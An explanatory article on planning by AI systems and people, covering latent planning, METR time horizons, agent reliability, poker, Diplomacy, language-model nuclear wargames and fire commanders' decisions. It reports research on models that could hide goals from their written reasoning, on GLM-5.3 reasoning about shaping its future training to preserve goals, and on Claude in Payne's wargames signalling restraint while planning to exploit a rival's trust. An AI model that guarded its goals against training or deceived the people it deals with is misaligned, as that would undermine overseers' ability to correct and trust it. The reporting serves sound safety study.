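These experiments show that a network trained to predict the next token can take later words into account when choosing the next one. Haiku prepared for a word at the end of a line, and Gemma-2-2B wrote a comma because it would need a "1" later. Haiku also had two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", active at once, which is at least compatible with choosing between alternatives.

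A long strategy requires more than the planning shown in these studies. In the rhyme studies, the model planned only a few words ahead, and no uncertain outcomes or other agents could stop it from writing the rhyme. The Sokoban network could plan a route across a whole level, but it saw the entire board, its moves had predictable results, and it had practised on the same kind of puzzle millions of times.

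A language model also does not need to keep a long plan entirely in its hidden states, because it can write down a step and read it again later. The plans of several hundred steps that Corrêa and colleagues found therefore do not imply hidden plans of the same length, since a model may prepare a written plan a few tokens at a time.

The short-range plans found in open models are also poor evidence of how far ahead the best current models plan. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size, and their largest model had only 14 billion parameters. They suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because the training text supplies the correct next word even when the model has failed to prepare for it. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so this training may encourage planning more strongly. Reasoning models have had a lot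 of it, but none of these studies tested whether it lengthens their hidden plans.

Hanna and Ameisen also study latent planning because a model could use it to pursue a goal missing from its written reasoning. They saw little complex planning of any kind in Qwen-3. A hidden goal would be harder to find than a planned rhyme, since there may be no single word that reveals it. They propose starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or a suggestion, and tracing which internal representations caused it.

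## Keeping a long plan on course

A language model that writes down its steps can follow a much longer plan than its hidden states could hold. But as it works longer, more of its actions will fail and more of its predictions will turn out wrong. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than finding the skill or knowledge for any single one.

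### Subgoals, checks and notes

Suppose an agent has to move an online shop's order records from an old database to a new one. It can divide the goal into *subgoals*, which are intermediate conditions it can test separately. First the new database must contain every order, then the shop's software must read from it, and finally the old database must be off. The agent plans the first subgoal in detail and leaves the others rough, because what it finds along the way will probably change them.

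The agent copies the records and checks the result by counting. The old database has 12,000 orders and the new one has 11,940. The agent finds that the missing 60 are refunds, which the old database keeps in a separate table. It replans by adding a step to copy the refunds and revising the second subgoal, since the shop's software will have to find refunds in a new place. Counting would not have revealed an error such as 60 orders with the wrong price.

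The agent then writes a note of what it has copied, what it learned about refunds and what remains to be done. The harness may later drop or condense the agent's early history, and without the note the agent might copy the refunds twice.

Ordinary software can do some of this work. In the maze of Zeng and colleagues, a harness carried out finished plans. GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to check its predictions.

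### How errors accumulate

If each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the task, an agent completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Small differences in p can therefore greatly change the chance of finishing a long plan.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

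An agent that repairs its own errors is more likely to complete a long plan. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps. If it repairs none of them, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs half, it succeeds 61% of the time. If it repairs nine in ten, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and it succeeds 90% of the time, as often as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none.

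The sooner an agent finds an error, the less work it has to redo. Suppose it has a 1% chance of error at each step, tests its work perfectly, and goes back to the last point that passed. On a 100-step task, it needs an average of 2.7 attempts, or 273 steps, if it tests only at the end, but 111 steps if it tests after every ten. On a 1,000-step task, it needs an average of 23 million steps if it tests only at the end and 1,106 if it tests after every ten. Subgoals therefore help even when they don't make any step easier, because the agent can test its work at each one and return there if a later test fails.

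The maze agent of Zeng and colleagues took 27,819 actions, so it must have recovered from errors along the way. Even at 99.99% reliability per action, the chance of making that many without an error is only 6%. A player can usually walk back from a wrong turn in a maze, but some errors in other tasks, such as deleting the only copy of a database, can't be undone.

These calculations also assume that errors are independent. An agent with a wrong rule may repeat its mistake each time it retries, and its checks may rely on the same rule. For example, if the agent believes that refunds are not orders, it will leave them out of both the copy and the count.

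### METR's time horizon

Reliability per step is hard to measure because tasks don't divide naturally into steps. One agent may edit a file in a single action while another takes twenty. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) instead proposed measuring tasks by the time people need for them. A model's *50% time horizon* is the typical human time for tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model runs, so a model with a two-hour horizon might work for ten minutes or five hours on a two-hour task.

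METR's early 2026 version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering and AI research. They take people from about a second to more than 20 hours, and METR notes that none takes more than 30. METR estimated these times by paying people with relevant skills to attempt the tasks. *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that people failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, while the models had no time limit. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours.

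If METR has no successful human attempt at a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take a person. Most of the long tasks have estimated lengths, because METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

Each model typically attempts each task eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

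chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task in human time and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For example, a model with h = 4 hours and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of one hour.

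### Estimates and their limits

On these tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Among models released since 2023, the longest horizons doubled about every 131 days. In March 2026, METR estimated 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, after correcting a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent estimates by up to a quarter.

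That last figure is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR can estimate the task length at which a model usually fails only if the model fails enough tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

The time horizons of newer models are hard to measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, as four hours. If its curve had the same slope as Opus 4.6's, its 50% horizon would be about 41 hours, longer than any task in the suite. Naam also describes an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available late that year, but this is extrapolated from Anthropic's general index of capability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues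 (2026) conclude in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

The choice of statistical method also affects the measured time horizon. METR found that Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, which made the whole fitted curve shallower. When an analyst changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changes only improved its results. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

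The mix of tasks can have an even larger effect. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because it did so well on a few public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

The human timings are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. But METR's average ignores people who gave up or ran out of time, so it probably understates how hard some tasks are for people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including those attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. The trend is therefore much better established than any one model's horizon.

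Even with perfect timings, the same proportional increase in human time would not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming a steady relation between human time and difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

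### Do models fail at a constant rate?

The time horizon can be used to test the simple arithmetic of error. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/h), and it succeeds 80% of the time when

t/h = log 0.8 / log 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours, so its 80% horizon should be about 3 hours 51 minutes. METR's figures imply about 70 minutes, or 0.10 of the 50% horizon. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a similarly low ratio of 0.09, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's earlier suite, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

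The table compares the chance of success on METR's curve for Opus 4.6 with the chance under a constant failure rate.

| Task length in human time | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 94% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% |

On METR's curve, the model does worse on short tasks than a constant rate predicts, and better on long ones. Part of this difference comes from the measurement, because occasional failures on trivial tasks and errors in the human timings both make the curve shallower. METR tried a curve with one slope for all models, which best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. With a correction for noise, this curve gives Opus 4.6 horizons of 7 hours 51 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes, a ratio of 0.19, so the gap is smaller but still substantial.

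The rest may come from differences between tasks of the same length. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of getting through each hour on half of its tasks and a 98% chance on the other half. The ratio is 0.32 for each half alone. When the halves are mixed, nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are of the easier kind. It succeeds on 80% of 58-minute tasks and 50% of 4.8-hour tasks, so the ratio is 0.20.

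An agent could also become less likely to fail as it works, for example by coming to understand the task or building good tests. METR scores each attempt only at the end, so its data cannot distinguish this from the effect of mixing easy and hard tasks. Either way, dividing a model's horizon into steps does not give its reliability per step. A 12-hour horizon also does not make it safe to leave a model alone with a two-hour task, since on METR's curve Opus 4.6 fails about a quarter of those.

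### Research tasks inside AI companies

Recovering from mistakes is easier in METR's tasks than in much real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences from real work that Kwa and colleagues acknowledge: a program scores every task, no other agents interfere, resources are seldom scarce, and very few tasks penalize mistakes. An agent that can retry after a failure without penalty needs less foresight than one whose first attempt counts.

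OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks from the company's own research work without human help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

These figures allow a second test of the constant failure rate. The longer tasks take about twice as long, so if the failure rate were constant, their success rate would be the square of that for the shorter tasks. This predicts 5% in March and 21% in October, well below the reported 13% and 35%. The test is rough, because the average task length in each group may not be the middle of its range, and researchers may hand over a long task only when it looks suitable for an agent. Still, METR's data depart from a constant rate in the same direction.

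Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. Agents still had trouble with research judgement and planning experiments, and work that looked finished could contain mistakes that the agents had missed and that took people substantial effort to correct.

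People can do part of an agent's planning for it. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, while the 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours counts only work done without help, so the two results need not conflict. A supervisor who defines the task chooses the goal and often the main subgoals, and one who reviews the work halfway through also checks progress and decides whether to replan. OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, so its agents mostly plan the steps in between.

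Naam draws a harsher conclusion from the companies' data, calculating that agents can do tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google with 80% success, and that forecasts based on METR's test overstate these lengths by a factor of 33 to 41. Those multiples exaggerate the error in the test itself because they rest on extrapolated horizons. The four hours that Naam gives for Mythos Preview is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Much of that gap could come from how people's time is counted, since Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people METR has in mind. But OpenAI's agents in October ran on newer models than Mythos Preview, which widens the gap. Naam is right that a horizon measured on tidy tasks should not be taken as the length of job that an agent can do reliably at work.

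### One long project without a supervisor

METR has also tested agents on a single open-ended project, the NanoGPT speedrun, with nobody directing them. Volunteers in the speedrun compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six models an already highly optimised version of the speedrun from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 per run.

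The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% speedup, so $10,000 of their work would buy about 4%. The agents were better value than people only for small improvements, up to a total cost of $3,300 for the best agent.

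The human figure is very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. Stronger models have also come out since then. The speedrun tests inventiveness as much as planning, but it requires a kind of persistence that a task with a known solution does not. Contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so a good planner has to decide repeatedly whether to improve an idea or abandon it. The planner also needs a way to distinguish a 1% gain from chance.

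### Aims that outlast the task

In all of these tests, somebody gives the agent a goal that ends with the task, but one model sometimes looked further ahead. In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that a model could preserve bad goals by the same reasoning.

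This is evidence that a model can predict how an action will affect things beyond its current task, and can act for that reason. Such an aim might persist even without notes or memory, because training can make the same reasoning more likely in later versions. But the behaviour was occasional, and having a distant aim is much easier than carrying out a long plan to achieve it. An agent moving a database can count the records and copy the missing ones, but a model in training never sees its successors, so it cannot find out whether its action had the effect it predicted.

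## Planning when opponents and partners respond

Planning is harder against an opponent because the opponent also makes predictions. The value of an action depends on the opponent's reply, which depends on what the opponent expects. The agent that moved the order records didn't have this problem because nobody was trying to stop it. In chess, both players see the whole board and take turns, so a program can search through the possible replies. Such a search is less straightforward when players move at the same time or hide what they know.

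### Why a predictable plan loses

Suppose a convoy brings supplies to a town every week, and a raider wants to stop it. The convoy can deliver ten loads by the bridge or six by the ford, which is slower. The raider can watch only one crossing, and a convoy that meets the raider delivers nothing. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

| Loads delivered | Raider watches the bridge | Raider watches the ford |
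|---|---|---|
| Convoy takes the bridge | 0 | 10 |
| Convoy takes the ford | 6 | 0 |

If the raider tossed a coin to decide where to wait, the bridge would be the better plan, averaging five loads against three for the ford. But if the convoy takes the bridge every week, the raider learns to wait there and the town gets nothing. Always taking the ford or alternating between the two fails in the same way once the raider notices the pattern.

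The convoy can protect itself by choosing its road at random. If it takes the bridge with probability p, it delivers an average of 6(1 − p) loads when the raider watches the bridge and 10p when the raider watches the ford. At p = 3/8, both averages are 3.75. The convoy could announce these odds in advance and still expect 3.75 loads. Tossing a coin would be worse, because a raider who always watched the bridge would cut the average to three. The convoy has to use the bridge less often than the ford, even though the bridge is the better road, because the raider has more reason to watch it.

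Game theorists call a rule like this a *mixed strategy*. The raider's best mixture is to watch the bridge five times in eight. When both sides use their best mixtures, neither can gain by changing its own, so the pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*.

Equilibrium play is safe, but it misses chances to exploit a predictable opponent. If the raider watches the bridge out of habit, the convoy could deliver six loads a week by always taking the ford. But the convoy would then be predictable too, and would lose everything on the day the raider moved to the ford. A planner therefore has to decide how far to trust its model of the opponent.

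### Poker

In poker, a bet also gives the opponent information about hidden cards. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100 in the last round. The opponent must risk $100 to win $200, so calling pays if more than a third of such bets are bluffs. A player who never bluffs lets the opponent fold safely, and one who bluffs on half of these bets loses money to an opponent who always calls. If a third of the bets are bluffs, the opponent does equally well by calling or folding.

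Specialised programs come close to playing this way. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues created a benchmark that tests language models, including GPT-5.4, against one of them, GTO Wizard AI. That program beat Slumbot, the winner of a 2018 computer poker competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets.)

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* reports that language models could not compete with traditional poker algorithms. The models relied on rules of thumb, misunderstood facts about the game, and sometimes failed to carry out their plans, acting against their own reasoning.

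Tournaments between language models are harder to interpret, because the winner may just have had weak opponents. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 won a five-day tournament of nine models by playing the most consistent game, and that the models had trouble with bluffing and basic arithmetic. In Ohanian's *LLM Poker Arena* (2026), six models played 15 two-player matches of 1,000 hands each. GPT-5.2 did best, winning 143 big blinds per 100 hands. With the usual compulsory bets, a player who folded every hand would lose only 75, so GPT-5.2's opponents did worse on average than if they had always folded, though luck may account for part of the margin.

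A model can also write a program to play for it. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had models write poker programs that competed at six-player tables, and Claude 4 Sonnet's program did best. A program can use random numbers to bluff with a probability of exactly one in three, which a model that decides each hand in words may be unable to do.

### Cicero and Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game about Europe before the First World War. Its seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously. A player usually needs another's support to capture territory, but promises are not binding. An equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent in a two-player contest like the convoy's, but that guarantee does not hold with seven players. A player therefore has to predict what these particular opponents will do and persuade some of them to help.

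In 2022, a team at Meta introduced Cicero, the first AI system to play Diplomacy at a human level. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes how it combined a language model with a separate planner. Cicero predicted each player's moves from the board and its conversations. The planner looked for good replies to those predictions, but stayed close to moves that people would plausibly make, because human allies would not understand or support a strategy too unlike their own. The language model then wrote messages that fitted the plan. For example, if Cicero was playing France and planned to enter Belgium with English help, it could ask England for it. England's answer would change the predictions, and Cicero could plan again.

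Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. These results measure the whole system, so they do not show how much of its success came from persuasion rather than good tactics.

General language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a harness for this in *Democratizing Diplomacy* and found that larger models did best, although smaller ones played adequately.

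*DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model trained specifically for Diplomacy without messages. The model played one power against six copies of another agent, and Cicero was one of the agents it faced. DipLLM won 22.3% of its games. Equally good players would average one in seven, or 14.3%, if every game had a winner. But the agents in this test, including Cicero, played without their equilibrium search, so the result does not show that DipLLM could beat Cicero at full strength.

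Some Diplomacy tests leave out the opponents' planning. The basic test in *SPIN-Bench* (2025) has a model play France, without negotiation, against six powers that never attack. This measures whether the model can handle the rules and the map, so *SPIN-Bench* adds games with two to five active agents.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Wargames put players in conflicts for which little real evidence exists. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in simulated conflicts between nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

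In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games in which two models led rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next action, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and an action. The two sides acted simultaneously, choosing from 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on population centres. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

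By Payne's count, 95% of games reached tactical nuclear use and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Claude crossed the tactical threshold in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. After one side took an action at the tactical level or above, the other de-escalated only 18% of the time, or 14% according to another table in the study.

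These counts probably overstate how often the models chose to use nuclear weapons. Payne's tactical category includes every action scored at 450 or more, but the actions at 850 and 950 are only threats to attack cities. The simulation also gave actions at the nuclear level a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally turning into more extreme ones.

A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's totals mix these accidents with the models' choices. Of the three full strategic wars, Gemini chose one, and accidents caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen less extreme actions. Payne reports this too, but some news coverage didn't make the distinction. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, wrongly describes the accidents as cases where models went further than they had reasoned was appropriate.

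### What the deadline changed

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and a game still undecided at its deadline went to the side that held more territory. Only one of these was decided that way. In the other 11, one side gained a large enough lead to win outright, often well before the deadline. The results below exclude games that models played against themselves, though the average action scores may include them.

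| Model | Wins–losses, no deadline | Wins–losses, deadline | Average action score, no deadline | Average action score, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour much when games had a deadline. In the open-ended games it avoided escalation and lost all four against other models. It crossed the tactical threshold in every game with a deadline, and won six of the eight against other models. If its six wins had been distributed at random among these 12 games, all six would have been in deadline games only about 3% of the time.

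The deadline limited the number of turns, not the time to think, so this is not evidence of how a model decides in a hurry. A known last turn changes what a good plan is, because a side that is behind has no later chance to recover and a side that attacks on that turn leaves its rival no turn to retaliate. GPT-5.2 cited the lack of a later chance to recover when it used a nuclear weapon on the last turn of a contest over minerals.

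The deadline games also had different scenarios from the open-ended ones. In one deadline game, each side read in its briefing that whoever struck first would probably survive, while the open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts of power. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadline explains the difference. The minerals scenario supports this argument, because it threatened only economic and technological loss and GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both its games there. Playing the same scenarios with and without a deadline would be a much better test.

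### Deception and prediction

Payne counts a signal as matching an action if their scores are within 50 points. GPT-5.2's signals matched its actions 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude's matched 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels Claude usually escalated further than it had signalled. Payne concludes that Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later.

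The scoring scale explains some of this pattern. Conventional actions all score 100 or less, so a model that signals military exercises (40) and launches a full-scale assault (80) counts as consistent. Most neighbouring nuclear actions are at least 100 points apart, so a one-step difference between them usually counts as a mismatch. According to Payne's description of a turn, each side saw the other's signal only after both had acted. A false signal could therefore affect a model's reputation but could not mislead its rival about that turn's action.

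Claude's private reasoning is better evidence of deception. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne quotes reasoning in which Claude expected its rival to count on continued restraint and wrote that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". The model predicted what its rival believed and chose an action that depended on that belief being wrong. But the format encouraged such reasoning, because the model was asked to give a signal separate from its action and to assess how well its rival could predict.

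Claude predicted its rival's action to within 50 points 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. The worst errors came when a rival abandoned a habit. In one game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns. Gemini relied on that pattern and predicted an all-out conventional attack next, but GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident then escalated into strategic war.

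### Models and experts in the same crisis

No people played Payne's games, so the results cannot show that people would have been more restrained under the same rules. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave language models and national security experts the same two-move wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts behaved alike on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model.

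The models' aggressiveness and the number of actions they chose also depended on whether they simulated a discussion between players or simply named the team's actions. The simulated players hardly interacted, and giving them different backgrounds and preferences did not produce the variation found among people. These models are now old, so we can infer little about current models from the size of the gap, but comparing models with people in this way is still the right kind of evidence.

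NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a five-turn game in which 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played against ChatGPT, which took the role of Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters. Such a game can show how people respond to a model's moves, but not whether Russian leaders would make the same moves.

### From the games to real strategy

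Payne finds it remarkable that no model ever made a concession. The rules may explain much of this. Territory went to the side that escalated further, and destroyed cities did not count against either side in the final result, so a player trying to win had little reason to concede.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found some support for this explanation. In their games between two nuclear powers, the models could describe any move and set their own goals. They avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was instead given the goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and cannot say whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

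Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models escalate because of their training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. The training text seldom includes the private discussions in which officials doubt those threats. League and Dawson saw a model apparently follow its training text in a set of Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the situation on the map.

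Payne anticipated the objection that Cold War details in the prompts had led the models to imitate history. *AI Arms and Influence* replies that the three models behaved very differently when given identical briefings, and that each kept its style whichever side it played. This is good evidence that the models differ, but the rules or the training texts could still have pushed all three towards escalation.

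The wording of a crisis also affects what models recommend. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for a single recommendation in each of 151 scenarios. They varied the countries and the framing, and repeated every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, between 8% and 23% of each model's answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the prompts. Seven of the models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

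Even the model that chose actual nuclear use most often did so in only 1.9% of its answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, 45% of such games would include it. Repeated decisions can therefore make a rare choice common, but they do not fully account for the 95% rate in Payne's games.

Newer models' decisions can still depend on the names in a scenario. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The language a model reasons in can also matter. Touchent (2026),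 in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding and that newer models may behave differently. Payne also says the study does not prove current systems dangerous, and defends such games as a way to learn how models reason. Panda and Reddie agree with that aim but think the games reveal little about crises between human leaders. League and Dawson reply that people and AI systems may make future decisions together, so the models' behaviour is worth studying for its own sake. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying only whether the game sets the goal and whether it supplies a menu of moves.

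Matlin and Riedl (2026) warn in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that when a language model also decides what happens after each move in a game, an unrealistic plan can succeed because the model judges it plausible. They recommend using open-ended wargames to expose failures in AI systems, but argue that no game involving a language model should inform real plans or policy without a safety case that others can audit.

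## How people plan when time is short

The models in Payne's games had no time limit on each turn, but a person facing a deadline uses up time by thinking. The van driver at the closed bridge can spend ten minutes comparing routes, but not forty, and still reach the pharmacy before noon. Researchers have studied how people cope with such limits in laboratories, at fires and in millions of online chess games.

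### Trading accuracy for speed

People who decide faster usually make more mistakes. Psychologists call this the *speed–accuracy trade-off*, and Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, notes that it appears in insects, rodents and primates. Standage, Blohm and Dorris (2014), in *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off*, describe the standard explanation, in which a decision maker collects unreliable evidence about the options and stops when the running total for one of them reaches a bound. A low bound makes decisions quick but more subject to chance.

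Suppose a driver has to judge which of two queues is moving faster, and each glance gives the right answer 60% of the time. The driver keeps glancing until one queue has looked faster a set number of times more than the other, then picks that queue.

| Lead required | Average number of glances | Chance of picking the faster queue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 8 | 77% |
| 5 | 19 | 88% |
| 10 | 48 | 98% |

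Raising the required lead from one to three takes seven more glances and adds 17 percentage points of accuracy. Raising it from five to ten takes 29 more glances and adds only 10 points. The best lead to require therefore depends on how serious a mistake would be and how valuable the time is.

The driver in this example already knows the two options. A planner may also have to think of options and predict the result of each, which takes much longer. Experts often avoid most of that work.

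### Recognising what to do

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 American fire commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. Each commander told the story from beginning to end. The interviewers then went through it again to find the points where the commander could have done something else. They found 156 such points, and the commanders had decided what to do in under a minute at 78% of them.

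The commanders rarely felt that they had chosen between options, although the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices. In 127 of the 156 cases, they recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what it normally requires, without considering anything else. They consciously compared options in 18 cases and had to invent a course of action in 11. They made 114 of the 127 recognition decisions in under a minute, but only five of the 18 decisions that involved comparing options. Klein and colleagues called their account the recognition-primed decision model.

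Recognition can also reveal that something is wrong. One officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than expected, and the house was becoming very hot and quiet. The officer didn't know why but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think the mismatch with the usual pattern of heat, sound and water was enough to warn the officer.

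People can recognise only what resembles their past experience. One of the fires, at an oil pumping station, lasted almost a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with. Firefighters compared options at eight of the 22 decision points in that fire, usually in a group, but at only ten of the 134 in the other incidents. They also had more time at the pumping station, so unfamiliarity may not be the only reason they compared options more often there.

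The study relies on memory, and people may not remember options they rejected at once. To guard against this, the interviewers asked about comparisons between options first. But they identified many of the decision points themselves, and when a commander could not name an alternative, they asked what a foolish novice might have done. They also did not measure how well different coders agreed, or judge whether the decisions were correct. The study is good evidence that experienced commanders seldom compare options consciously, but it doesn't show that they would have done worse by comparing them.

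### A game for measuring planning depth

Interviews cannot show how many steps ahead a person looks, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, measured this with a game simple enough to model but complex enough that planning helps. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions.

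The researchers modelled each player as a best-first search, which keeps extending whichever line of play currently looks best for both sides. The search estimates a position's value by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with the fourth square empty, and adding value for pieces near the centre.

The model also makes the kinds of mistakes people make. It prunes any move that looks much worse than the best one, so it can miss a win that starts with an unpromising move. To represent lapses of attention, it ignores a random selection of the patterns on the board before each move. If one of them is the opponent's three in a row, the model may fail to block it. It also adds random noise to its value estimates and stops searching at a random point.

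The researchers adjusted these settings until the model's moves resembled a particular player's. They defined that player's planning depth as the length of the best line of play in the model's search.

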